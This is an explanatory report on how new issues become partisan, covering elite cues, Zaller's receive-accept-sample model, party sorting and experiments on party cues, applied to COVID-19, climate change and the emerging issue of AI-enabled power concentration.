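# How new issues become partisan: elite cues, climate change, COVID-19 and AI-enabled power concentration

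## What does it mean for an issue to become partisan?

An issue is partisan when knowing which party people support helps predict what they think about it. Abortion has been partisan in the United States for decades. Other issues, such as confidence in medicine, became partisan recently and quickly. In 2018, 37% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the people running American medicine. By 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, the figures were 45% and 34%. These figures come from AP-NORC's *Amidst the Pandemic, Confidence in the Scientific Community Becomes Increasingly Polarized* (2022), which analyzes the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults conducted since 1972.

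Some party disagreements are easy to explain. People with high and low incomes have different stakes in a tax cut, for example, and may choose their party partly for that reason. Disagreements over new problems are more puzzling. When a virus appears, or scientists warn that the climate is warming, supporters of rival parties often start out with similar views but come to disagree within a few weeks or years. Both groups had access to the same evidence, and it gave Democrats no special reason to become more worried or Republicans to become less so. The leading explanation is that their leaders told them different things.

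Political scientists call those leaders elites. *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (Levendusky, 2010) uses the word in a narrow sense, to mean elected officials with some control over policy. A wider sense also includes the parties themselves and prominent partisan figures such as television hosts. It suits new issues better, because a host may well take a side before any senator does. An elite cue is a signal from one of these sources about which side to take. For example, if a Republican senator says she will vote against a bill, Republican voters who have never read it have a reason to doubt it.

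Cues can be clear or muddled, as Levendusky illustrates with abortion. In the early 1970s, both parties took centrist positions on average and had many members on each side, so voters who wanted to follow their party could not easily tell where it stood. By the late 1990s, most Democratic politicians were pro-choice and most Republican politicians were pro-life, which made each party's position clear.

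An emerging issue is one on which most people have no settled view and the parties have no known positions. Wearing a mask to the supermarket was an emerging issue in the first weeks of 2020. Few Americans had ever had reason to think about it, and even the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, did not recommend masks at first (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, *A tale of two pandemics*, 2023). Abortion in the early 1970s meets only half of this definition, because the parties had no clear position but many citizens already had firm convictions.

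### Measuring a partisan gap

The usual measure of division is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. Suppose two parties are the same size and 60% of each support a policy. The gap is zero, and a poll of the whole public finds 60% support. If support then rises to 80% in one party and falls to 40% in the other, the gap grows to 40 points, but overall support is still 60%, so the overall figure doesn't show the new division.

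Overall support sets only a loose limit on the gap between parties. If two parties are the same size and overall support is 60%, the gap could be anything from zero to 80 points, with all of one party and a fifth of the other in favor. Real electorates also contain independents and parties of unequal size, so overall support is a weighted average of the groups, but it still limits the gap only loosely.

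An issue can become more partisan even when overall opinion barely changes. Confidence in medicine among all adults went from 37% in 2018 to 38% in 2021, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 1 point to 11. Overall confidence in the scientific community also held steady, at 48% in 2021, but it rose from 51% to 64% among Democrats and fell from 42% to 34% among Republicans, widening the gap from 9 points to 30. AP-NORC warns that some of the apparent change may come from the survey's move from in-person interviews to the web during the pandemic. The question also asks about the people running each institution, so a falling figure doesn't necessarily mean that respondents doubt what scientists have discovered.

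The gap can mislead too when it stands alone. In the 2022 survey, 53% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in science, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. That is a gap of 31 points, almost the same as the year before, yet confidence had dropped by more than ten points in both parties. (The story puts the Democratic figure for 2018 at 55%, four points above the earlier report, so small differences between the two sources mean little.)

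Poll estimates of the gap between parties are also less precise than estimates for the whole sample. A simple random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points for the whole sample. If 400 of them are Democrats and 400 are Republicans, the margin on the difference between the two groups is about 7 points. A five-point gap in one such poll may therefore be due to chance, and repeated polls with the same wording are needed to show that a division is opening.

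A gap between the parties also doesn't show how people came to be on different sides. Suppose two parties have 100 voters each, and 60 in each party support a measure. Support could shift to 80 in the first party and 40 in the second because 20 opponents in the first came to favor the measure and 20 supporters in the second came to oppose it. The same shift could happen without anyone changing their mind about the measure, if 20 supporters moved from the second party to the first and 20 opponents moved from the first to the second.

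The second route helps explain the partisan gap in trust in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, a paper in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, covers half a century in which overall trust stayed high and stable. Fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did, and now the reverse is true. Much the same groups had lower trust throughout, including religious people and people without a college degree, but the party they supported changed. This slow exchange of voters cannot easily explain a gap that opens within weeks, but over decades it can produce much of the change that a casual reader would attribute to persuasion. To separate the two, researchers need to interview the same people more than once.

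### Sorting, polarization and dislike

Both routes in the example are forms of party sorting, the growing match between people's party and their position on an issue. The best-known account is Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009). In the 1970s both American parties had strong liberal and conservative wings. As politicians in Washington moved apart, voters could see more easily which views went with which party, and they brought the two into line, largely by changing their views to fit their party. Liberals gathered in one party and conservatives in the other, but only a small minority of voters became more extreme.

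Polarization is a different kind of change, in which opinions or the parties' positions move away from each other. Imagine a seven-point scale on which most people stand near the middle. If half of each party's voters move to one end and half to the other, the public has polarized but not sorted, because party still doesn't predict opinion. The 200 voters are an example of sorting without polarization. The number of supporters stayed at 120, so the public as a whole was no more divided than before, but it was much better sorted.

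Researchers have long disputed which of these happened in the United States. In *Polarization in the American Public* (2008), Fiorina, Abrams and Pope compared answers from 1984 and 2004 to six questions in the American National Election Studies, an academic election survey. Both ends of the scale grew while the middle shrank on only one question, about the government's responsibility for jobs and living standards, and only by a few points. The public moved left on two others, right on two, and hardly at all on abortion. But the parties' supporters did move modestly apart over roughly the same period. The average difference between them on 40 Pew Research Center questions rose from 10 points in 1987 to 14 in 2007.

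Sorting went much further on some issues than on others, which an average over 40 questions can hide. Even on abortion, sorting was far from complete. In 2004, a third of strong Democrats wanted abortion banned or allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, and two-fifths of strong Republicans took what Fiorina and colleagues count as a pro-choice position. Fiorina later wrote for the Hoover Institution that candidates, donors, activists and partisan commentators are very well sorted and ordinary citizens are much less so.

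The political scientist Alan Abramowitz disagrees with Fiorina. In his reply, *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), he calls sorting and polarization "two sides of the same phenomenon" and argues that both extend to the large majority of the public. In earlier work, he and Kyle Saunders had found that there were fewer moderates and that the average ideological distance between non-activist Democrats and Republicans had nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004.

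The second of those findings does little to resolve the debate, because sorting alone moves the party averages apart. The number of moderates is a better test, but surveys disagree about it. Fiorina and colleagues report no change since the 1970s on the General Social Survey's scale, and more moderates on Gallup's. This debate matters less for explaining how a new issue becomes partisan than its intensity suggests, because sorting is enough to produce a wide gap between the parties, whether or not anyone has moved to an extreme.

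*The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) defines affective polarization as animosity between the parties, with ordinary Americans increasingly disliking and distrusting people on the other side. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the other party's rating from that of their own. The average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mostly because people felt colder towards the other party.

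Partisans can feel this hostility even when they agree about policy. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two high school students for a college scholarship. When the students differed by party, about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the one from their own party. An issue can therefore remain nonpartisan even where the parties' supporters dislike each other intensely, although that dislike may make it easier for the issue to become partisan.

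### Belief, concern, remedies and behavior

Saying that an issue has become partisan is often too vague, because people can divide separately over at least four things: whether a problem exists, how much it worries them, what the government should do about it, and what they do themselves. Someone can accept that the climate is warming, not worry about it, oppose a carbon tax and cycle to work. If a survey asked only one question about climate, the wording would largely determine which side that person appeared to be on.

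For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 American adults between March 20 and 23, 2020, asking 38 questions about behavior, attitudes and policy. They adjusted for age, income, education, state and other characteristics so that partisan differences would not simply reflect, for example, how many Democrats live in cities.

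Democrats already gave higher estimates of the death toll than Republicans and were more worried. The gap in behavior varied by activity. Democrats were 19 points more likely to have looked for information about the virus and 17 points more likely to be avoiding contact with others, but only 9 points more likely to be washing their hands more often. The researchers detected no difference in visits to the doctor. Democrats gave more support to canceling public events and to paid sick leave, but the researchers found no party difference over aid to firms, limits on domestic travel or whether state governments should take the lead. A poll that covered only travel limits would therefore have suggested national unity, despite the party difference over sick leave.

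Behavior is hard to measure because surveys usually record only what people say they do. Gadarian and colleagues point out that Democrats may exaggerate their caution, and Republicans their lack of it, to show which side they are on. Fan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using location data from more than 35 million smartphones, and found large differences in movement between counties that had voted differently in 2016. The data don't show each phone owner's party, so this is evidence about places more than about people, but it makes it hard to dismiss the survey answers as mere exaggeration. Fan and colleagues also found that gaps in some behaviors narrowed while the authorities required those behaviors, though people can comply with a rule without coming to agree about the danger behind it.

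### AI-enabled power concentration

All of these distinctions apply to AI-enabled power concentration, an issue on which few people have yet formed a view. The term refers to one person or a small group using AI to gain or keep power without the usual checks. A president might give police and military work to AI systems that obey only the president's office, so that carrying out an unlawful order would no longer require the cooperation of thousands of officials. A company with far more advanced AI than its rivals might use it to dominate markets, news and lobbying until no regulator could restrain the company.

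Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote an introduction to AI-enabled power concentration for 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice on global problems. In *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes the risk that a small group can "amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else." This could happen without a coup. In one scenario Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Americans grow rich and keep voting, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

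People who want safeguards against AI-enabled power concentration have practical reasons to care whether the issue becomes partisan. Limits on what a president or a large company may do with AI would generally need legislation. If only one party wants such a law, the other may block it, or repeal it after taking power.

Partisanship also creates a problem specific to AI-enabled power concentration. Anyone who tries to concentrate power is likely to have a party, or at least allies in one, and objections from their own side will matter most. If worry about AI and power has by then become a sign of belonging to the other party, people on their own side will be the least likely to object. This is true whichever party is in office.

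High overall concern in a poll would therefore be weak evidence that the issue is not partisan. It could hide a gap between the parties, as the arithmetic above shows, or people could agree about the danger but split over any particular remedy. Democrats and Republicans might even give the same answer for incompatible reasons, each thinking of a government run by the other.

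## How does a leader's position divide the public?

When a party leader takes a position on a new issue, many people never hear about it. Those who do may agree, object, or forget it before a pollster calls. The political scientist John Zaller built these possibilities into his receive-accept-sample (RAS) model of public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call it the most influential theory of how opinions form, although it did poorly in their test.

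### Receiving, accepting and sampling

Zaller uses "receive" to mean both coming across a message and understanding it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a political message, whichever side it comes from. A speech on trade policy will probably reach someone who reads political news every day, but may never reach someone who watches only sports.

Whether people accept a message they receive depends on their predispositions, meaning their lasting values, interests and loyalties. But people resist a message that conflicts with their predispositions only if they notice the conflict. This is the resistance axiom, one of four that *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (Magazinnik, 2020) quotes from Zaller's book. A Republican who hears that a new rule would reduce fraud, and doesn't know that Democrats wrote it, has no partisan reason to be suspicious. Paying attention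 to politics therefore exposes people to more messages and makes them choosier about which ones to believe.

The third step takes place when someone is asked for an opinion. Zaller thought that people rarely have an answer ready, so they average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. In *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter of the book, Zaller (1992) explains a change of attitude as a shift in the balance of those considerations rather than a conversion.

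A simplified example shows why opinions on new issues are easy to change. Suppose a voter has accepted three arguments for a measure and one against, and answers a pollster with whichever comes to mind first. She has a 75% chance of saying yes. If she then accepts two more arguments against the measure, that chance falls to 50%. If she had started with thirty arguments for it and ten against, the same two arguments would have lowered her chance of saying yes only from 75% to 71%.

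The first two steps determine whether a message changes anything. In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991), an article that came out a year before the book, Zaller modeled opinion change as reception followed by acceptance, which gives a simple formula:

Pr(change) = Pr(receive) × Pr(accept, given received)

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, the result is low if either one is low. Opinions may therefore stay the same both among inattentive people, who hear little, and among attentive people, who reject much of what they hear.

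### United and divided leaders

If the leaders of both parties support a measure, neither party's voters have a partisan reason to resist it. Suppose attentive people in both parties receive the leaders' message with probability 0.9 and, if they receive it, accept it with probability 0.8, while for inattentive people the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The message then persuades 72% of the attentive and 21% of the inattentive in each party, so no gap opens between the parties. Zaller calls this the mainstream effect.

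For example, in late summer 1971, with inflation close to 7%, President Nixon announced wage and price controls on television. This was a major departure from his administration's policy, and commentators of all political views praised it. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, another chapter of Zaller's (1992) book, describes two sets of surveys that measured the reaction. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Support among Democratic activists barely changed, but they had tended to favor controls already. Among the public as a whole, support rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. The announcement was a surprise, so the activists were probably not already changing their minds before it. But Republican activists were both loyal to Nixon and attentive to politics, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

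Now suppose one party's leader endorses a measure so new that nobody supports it yet, and the other party's leader is known to disagree. The probabilities below are invented.

| Group | Receives | Accepts, if received | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, leader's party | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Attentive, other party | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Inattentive, leader's party | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Inattentive, other party | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

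The partisan gap is 63 points among attentive people and 9 points among the rest. If a fifth of each party's voters are attentive, the gap across the whole public is about 20 points.

Inattentive people divide less because few of them hear the message and those who do often miss its partisan meaning. As a result, inattentive opponents who hear it accept it four times as often as attentive ones. Heavy news coverage could bring the message to most inattentive people. If they also received it with probability 0.9, the gap among them would rise from 9 points to 27, even if they were no better at telling whose message it was.

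The gaps are the same if the public starts evenly divided and the other leader sends an equally strong message against the measure. Among attentive people, support rises from 50% to 81.5% in the first party and falls to 18.5% in the second, while overall support stays at 50%.

American opinion on the Vietnam War went from consensus to division. In 1964, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorize military force. Caughey (2013), in *Public Opinion*, reproduces Zaller's graphs of support for the war in 1964, 1966 and 1970, which show a mainstream pattern giving way to a polarized one. The best evidence for Zaller's explanation comes from the years between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war in that period, while highly informed liberals turned against it, as Zaller (2012) recalls in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of the book. The message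 in favor of the war reached both groups, but the message against it was still so faint that only the people who followed politics most closely picked it up. If liberals had come to oppose the war simply by reasoning from their values, it is hard to see why the moderately informed would have first moved in the other direction. Still, this was the only breakdown of a consensus to which Zaller applied the full model.

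Later surveys fit the model too. In 2008, Democrats and Republicans differed most among the best-informed voters on a wide range of issues, from taxes to handguns. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of people who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of the others. Neither view implies the other, so Zaller suspects that people took both from the same leaders. A single survey can't rule out that well-informed people worked out both positions from their own values, but that explanation is harder to apply to views on the federal deficit. In December 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. In December 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so, and the reversal was largest among the best informed.

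Canada's 1988 election supports only the first step of the model. The campaign was about a free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and both main opposition parties opposed. Dobrzynska and Blais used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each day of the campaign. As the first step predicts, the most politically aware third were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65%) than the least aware third (30%). The second step predicts that, among people who had received the parties' messages, the highly aware would be more likely than others to form an opinion that matched their predispositions, but they were not.

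Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce campaign, anyone who hears the messages can connect them to their own values. Zaller's theory allows for this, since attention should matter less when messages are intense and familiar, but Dobrzynska and Blais object that those terms are loose enough to fit almost any result afterwards. In *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus argue that people can sometimes evaluate information without cues from partisan leaders, and that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts. Zaller replied that the core of the model still fits the Iraq case, but accepted that news may influence opinion independently.

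I expect the first step of the model to hold on most new issues, because people who ignore politics will rarely know who has said what. The small gap among inattentive people is less dependable, and a long, loud argument could remove it.

### From politicians to the public

Zaller's model describes what happens once leaders have taken sides. Edward Carmines and James Stimson's theory of issue evolution covers a longer process, in which a disagreement among politicians gradually becomes one among voters. Their main case is race, an issue on which Democrats and Republicans rarely competed for much of the twentieth century. From 1964, the parties took opposing positions on whether the federal government should promote integration in schools and housing.

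*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) reports that members of Congress were the first to change their behavior over desegregation. The public's idea of where each party stood changed next, followed by people's feelings about the parties. Their book, *Issue evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1989), also examines presidential campaigns and party activists. Activists link politicians to ordinary voters, because they follow politics closely enough to notice early that a party has moved, and voters are more likely to know an activist than a senator.

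Sorting can take years partly because politicians change first, and people who pay them little attention then have to notice the change.

But the process may start with activists rather than politicians, as Zaller argues in his 2012 reassessment. Leaders of the labor movement and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People worked together to gain representation in the Democratic Party. Feminists later did something similar on abortion, and from 1976 they were strong enough to ensure that the party's presidential nominees were pro-choice. Religious conservatives became active in Republican presidential nominations in the 1980s and in congressional nominations in the 1990s. In each case, people who cared intensely about one issue gained influence over the party's choice of candidates, and the candidates then spread the new position to everyone else.

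The public responded slowly and unevenly to the abortion split. Zaller cites Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who used interviews with the same people in 1982 and 1997. The correlation between party and abortion attitudes (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) rose from 0.07 to 0.22 overall, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Some people changed their view of abortion to fit their party, and others changed party. Achen and Bartels expected women to be more likely than men to change party because women knew and cared more about the issue.

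The political scientist Neil O'Brian gives the public a larger role. In *How racial realignment ignited the culture war*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview, he argues that Americans' racial attitudes were linked to their views on other cultural issues well before the parties emphasized the connection, so when the parties divided over race, they attracted voters who already disagreed about much else. If O'Brian is right, politicians had less freedom to decide which positions belonged together than a purely top-down account implies. When a new issue touches on existing attitudes, voters may already be divided along party lines before any leader mentions it.

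### Why people follow a cue

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill on how water companies set their prices. A Democratic voter knows nothing about it, but she learns that the Democratic governor supports it and decides to support it too. Researchers have proposed several reasons why she might do this, and they disagree about what would happen if she learned more about the bill.

She may be using the governor's support as a shortcut. She has agreed with the governor before, and relying on that saves her from having to study water pricing. This is sensible, and the governor's support should matter less to her once she has a clear summary of what the bill would do.

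She might instead follow the governor out of loyalty to her party, because supporting what Democrats support is part of being a Democrat. She would then follow the governor even if she understood the bill well, so a summary of the bill should make little difference. A reminder of her party membership, however, might strengthen the cue's effect.

Under motivated reasoning, she reads the summary but looks for reasons to agree with the governor. She quickly accepts the points that support the governor's position and searches the others for flaws. More information gives her more material for defending that position, so it could leave the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged or even widen it, particularly among people who are good at arguing.

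She may also be responding to a perceived social norm. If so, she infers from the governor's support what other Democrats think, and she doesn't want to differ from them. A poll showing that most Democrats disagree with the governor would change her impression of the norm, but facts about water prices would not. The cue should also have less effect if she is sure that nobody will find out her answer.

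*If Only Citizens Had a Cue* (Leeper and Slothuus, 2016) reviews experiments that bear on the first two explanations. In several, information about a policy influenced people as much as a party's endorsement did, and partisans sometimes went against their own party when the other side had stronger arguments. This is what we would expect if people used party cues as a shortcut, and it is evidence against simple loyalty. But the size of the effect varies widely. In one review the paper cites, the average effect of a party cue ranged from 3% to 43% of the length of the opinion scale, so a single motive is unlikely to explain all the results.

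Their own study followed a new issue in Denmark, whether the country should join a European court for patent disputes. They interviewed 6,418 people in the summer of 2013, when there had been almost no public debate, and interviewed most of them again before the referendum in May 2014. The share who knew their party's position rose from 32% to 74%. People who learned their party's position tended to adopt it if it fitted their general attitude to the European Union, or if they had no strong attitude. They resisted the party's position when it conflicted with their attitude to the EU.

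These Danish voters used their party's position to work out how an obscure question related to something they already cared about, rather than following it blindly. But party loyalty may be weaker in Denmark's multiparty system than in the United States, and the patent court was obviously connected to an old argument over European integration. Voters facing an issue with no such connection would have less reason to resist their party's position.

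### Cues from the other party

In Zaller's formula, a leader can fail to persuade the other party's voters but can't push them towards the opposite position, because the probability of persuading them can't fall below zero. But an out-party cue may have that effect. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson tested this during the 2008 presidential campaign and reported the results in *Polarizing Cues* (2012).

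Nicholson asked people about immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures, two issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. One group read only a description of the policy, a second also learned that Obama supported it, and a third that McCain did. As Nicholson explains in a summary for the American Journal of Political Science (2014), neither candidate's endorsement raised support in his own party. But McCain's endorsement made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy, and Obama's had the same effect on Republicans. In another experiment, President Bush's endorsement did not persuade Republicans and turned Democrats against the policy. Using party names instead of politicians' names did not have this effect.

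So a leader could divide the public even if no one on the other side spoke. Caughey describes a similar argument by Adam Berinsky that people could work out which side they ought to be on in the Iraq war from Bush's support for it, even if they had heard no opposing message. The simple formula leaves out that people can also take a cue from who is speaking.

The lack of any effect within a leader's own party is more surprising, and seems to conflict with the jump among Republican activists in 1971. One possible reason is that many people in the control group already knew what their candidate thought, so those who read the extra sentence learned nothing new from it. Nixon, by contrast, had just changed his position. The 2008 results also come from a presidential campaign, when feelings about the candidates were probably at their strongest. The results are good evidence that out-party cues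 can backfire, but weaker evidence that leaders can't persuade their own voters on a new issue.

### Chance and the first movers

Leaders' positions can explain why a new issue divides the parties without explaining which side each party takes. The side each party takes may depend partly on luck. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* by letting opinions on the same issues develop independently in separate groups.

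They ran two online experiments, with 2,271 and 2,310 American participants, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to ten groups, or "worlds", that had no contact with one another. They used a pretest to choose 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, about which people had few existing opinions and the parties differed little. In two of the worlds, participants said whether they agreed with each statement without seeing other people's answers. In the other eight, they first saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree in their own world, with the statement shown in blue for Democrats or red for Republicans. Each answer updated the information shown to the next person.

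In the first experiment, seeing this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties, from about 10 points to 29 among strong partisans and from about 8 to 21 among the rest. But on 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another.

The first few people to answer strongly influenced those who answered later. The gap among the first ten participants in a world correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted that later gap less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

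One statement was about robot lawyers, a form of AI. In one of the worlds, most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans disagreed. The experiment's main result is that such alignments can reverse when the same issue starts again, so this one is not a forecast of which party will be friendlier to AI.

Luck mattered less in the second experiment. Participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement, and they had to choose an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. These changes weakened the influence of earlier answers, although Macy and colleagues had expected them to strengthen it. The correlation with the first ten participants fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. Thinking about why a statement might appeal to one party apparently made people rely more on its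 content, and the results became more predictable.

Luck could matter more in real politics than in these worlds, because the participants never spoke to each other and saw no news reports or advertising, all of which might reinforce an early lead. But it could matter less, because the researchers picked issues with little partisan content, colored them by party and asked people to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". They also showed only which party was ahead, not by how much, so that a lead would be hard to reverse.

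The biggest difference between the experiment and politics is who moves first. In the experiment, the first movers were ordinary participants who happened to arrive early. In politics they are more likely to be senators, activists or television hosts, who have donors, ideologies and some idea of what their voters will accept. Their choices are much less random than the order in which ten strangers arrive at an online survey. The experiment therefore shows that the same issue can divide the parties in opposite ways, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. Such reversals are most plausible for issues with no clear connection to what either party already believes.

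## Do voters follow leaders, or leaders follow voters?

In Zaller's model, leaders take positions first, and voters then accept or reject them. This is one reason politicians and voters in the same party might agree about a new issue, but there are several others.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose Democratic politicians support a bill on delivery drones and Republican politicians oppose it, and 65% of Democratic voters and 35% of Republican voters want it to pass. The politicians may have persuaded the voters. But they may also have looked at the polls before choosing a side, since politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to avoid unpopular positions.

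Voters who already had a view of drones may instead have moved to the party that shared it. Politicians and voters may also have reacted separately to the same events. If drones kept crashing on farms, and most farmers and their representatives were Republicans, both groups might turn against drones because of the crashes.

A poll taken after the parties have divided fits all four explanations. Researchers have used three designs that do better.

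| Design | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing the same people repeatedly | Voters changing party; leaders adopting views their voters already held | Events that affect one party's supporters more than the other's |
| Repeated interviews around a sudden party reversal | The same, and slow trends in opinion | Whether voters followed the party or its arguments |
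| Showing a cue to people chosen at random | All three alternatives | Whether the effect is as large, or lasts, in ordinary politics |

### Interviewing the same voters again

In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. A voter who preferred Gore but liked the proposal could resolve the conflict by switching to Bush or by turning against the proposal. Either way, she would agree with her candidate in an election-day poll, so researchers would need to have interviewed her earlier to tell whether she had changed her vote or her opinion.

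In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz made this kind of comparison for a range of campaigns and other political upheavals. Even when an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who shared their view of it. More often, they adopted the view of the politician they already supported. They did, however, judge politicians on their performance in office.

These panels are good evidence that voters often change their opinions to match those of the politician they support. They can't show why, because politicians usually announce a position and argue for it at the same time. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, illustrate this problem with the 1976 debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. Viewers tended to adopt their favorite candidate's position on unemployment insurance. Democrats may have deferred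 to Carter's judgment, or Carter may have given them reasons that appealed to Democratic values, and interviews before and after the debate would look the same either way.

A party's sudden reversal provides a better test of whether leaders or voters move first, because its supporters' values are unlikely to change in the same few weeks. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) reports five rounds of interviews with the same Danes around the time of two such reversals. The Danish Liberal Party changed its position on how long people could receive unemployment benefits and on whether they could draw an early retirement pension, according to a summary from Aarhus University. Both were major, familiar programs that affected people's own finances, so voters had good reason to have their own views. Even so, people's opinions changed immediately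 and substantially when their party changed its position, including among those who had previously held the opposite view.

It's hard to explain this as a party catching up with its voters, since the voters' opinions should then have moved first. An economic shock that persuaded everyone the benefits were unaffordable wouldn't explain why opinion divided along party lines. *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, by Slothuus and Petersen, reports a similar division in its analysis of Danish party reversals in 2010–11, with shifts in opinion as large as those in experiments. Because this study overlaps with the later one, it is better evidence of the size of the effect than of whether it would happen elsewhere.

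Nemčok and colleagues extended the Danish work in a 2025 article on welfare cuts and again found that voters' preferences adapted to the party line. They suggest this could explain why researchers have long struggled to show that governments lose votes by cutting welfare, since voters who have come to accept a cut have no reason to punish anyone for it.

### The New Zealand flag

The Danish programs had been political for decades, whereas this report is about issues that start without party positions. New Zealand's flag is one of the few such issues that researchers asked about before parties took sides. A long-running national survey included a question about changing the flag in 2013, before anyone had proposed a referendum. By the time researchers repeated the question in 2016, Prime Minister John Key of the center-right National Party was campaigning for a new flag, and the center-left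 Labour Party was strongly opposed.

In *If They Say "Yes," We Say "No"*, Nicole Satherley and colleagues (2018) compared the answers that about 6,800 people gave in two different years. People's opinions tended to shift towards their preferred party's position. The NZ Herald reported that 30.5% of National voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved away from their earlier position.

Those percentages probably exaggerate the party leaders' influence. Some people would have given different answers three years later because they had answered carelessly the first time or had since seen the proposed designs. But neither explanation would lead National and Labour voters to move in opposite directions. The flag also had no obvious connection to taxes, welfare or anyone's income, so it is hard to argue that each party's supporters had worked out where their interests lay. People might have disagreed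 about the monarchy or national tradition, but those disagreements existed in 2013 too.

### Letters from legislators

Broockman and Butler tested whether voters would adopt a politician's position without being given reasons for it. Eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state agreed to send constituents official letters with randomly chosen content. For each legislator, the researchers picked four issues where the legislator's position was likely to be unpopular in the district, then asked registered voters about them by telephone. The letters took positions that the recipients did not already share. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers called again for what appeared to be an unrelated survey.

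In the first experiment, one legislator sent letters to about half of 1,146 voters and nothing to the rest. The researchers reached 395 of these voters again. The letter raised the average opinion score by 0.063, on a scale where 0 meant disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 meant undecided and 1 meant agreeing. Recipients were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree than people who received no letter.

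The other seven legislators took part in a second experiment, which covered 17 issues, from the minimum wage to private school vouchers. This time everyone received a letter, which either contained no policy position, stated a position with only a vague justification, or added several paragraphs of argument. The brief version moved opinion by 0.039 on the same scale, and the longer one moved it by 0.022. The longer version's effect could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two. If the arguments had been persuading people, the longer letters should have moved opinion more.

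Legislators also lost little approval by taking an unpopular position. Constituents who had disagreed with the position and received a letter stating it approved of their legislator as much as those whose letter stated no position. The results rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effects on opinion look small partly because many people ignore their mail. In the first experiment, just over half of the people who were sent a letter remembered getting something from the legislator, but so did 20% of those who were not sent one. If the letter influenced only the extra 30% or so, it moved them by about a fifth of the scale. This calculation is rough, because people can absorb a message and forget where it came from, but it shows that the average effect can depend heavily on how many people notice the cue.

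The experiment is less informative about party conflict. The letters went to registered voters, not just Democrats, and opinions did not vary noticeably more among people who received a position than among those who didn't. So a little-known state legislator can lead constituents without obviously driving any of them away. The effect may be quite different for a national figure whom half the country dislikes.

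### Liberal and conservative Trumps

A Republican who supports a tax cut after hearing that a Republican president supports it may have been reminded of her own values. Researchers can separate loyalty from values only if a leader takes positions that the party's supporters would normally reject. Donald Trump suited this test unusually well because he had made both liberal and conservative statements about the same policies.

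In an experiment for *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some participants that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and asked a third group for their opinions without mentioning him. Many Republicans followed him in either direction. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives were the most likely to do so. The result for conservatives is the most surprising, since people with firm conservative principles should have been the hardest to move to the left.

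The result for people who knew little about politics need not contradict Zaller, who found the widest party divisions among the best informed. An experiment shows everyone the cue, including people who would normally miss it and have few settled opinions with which to resist it.

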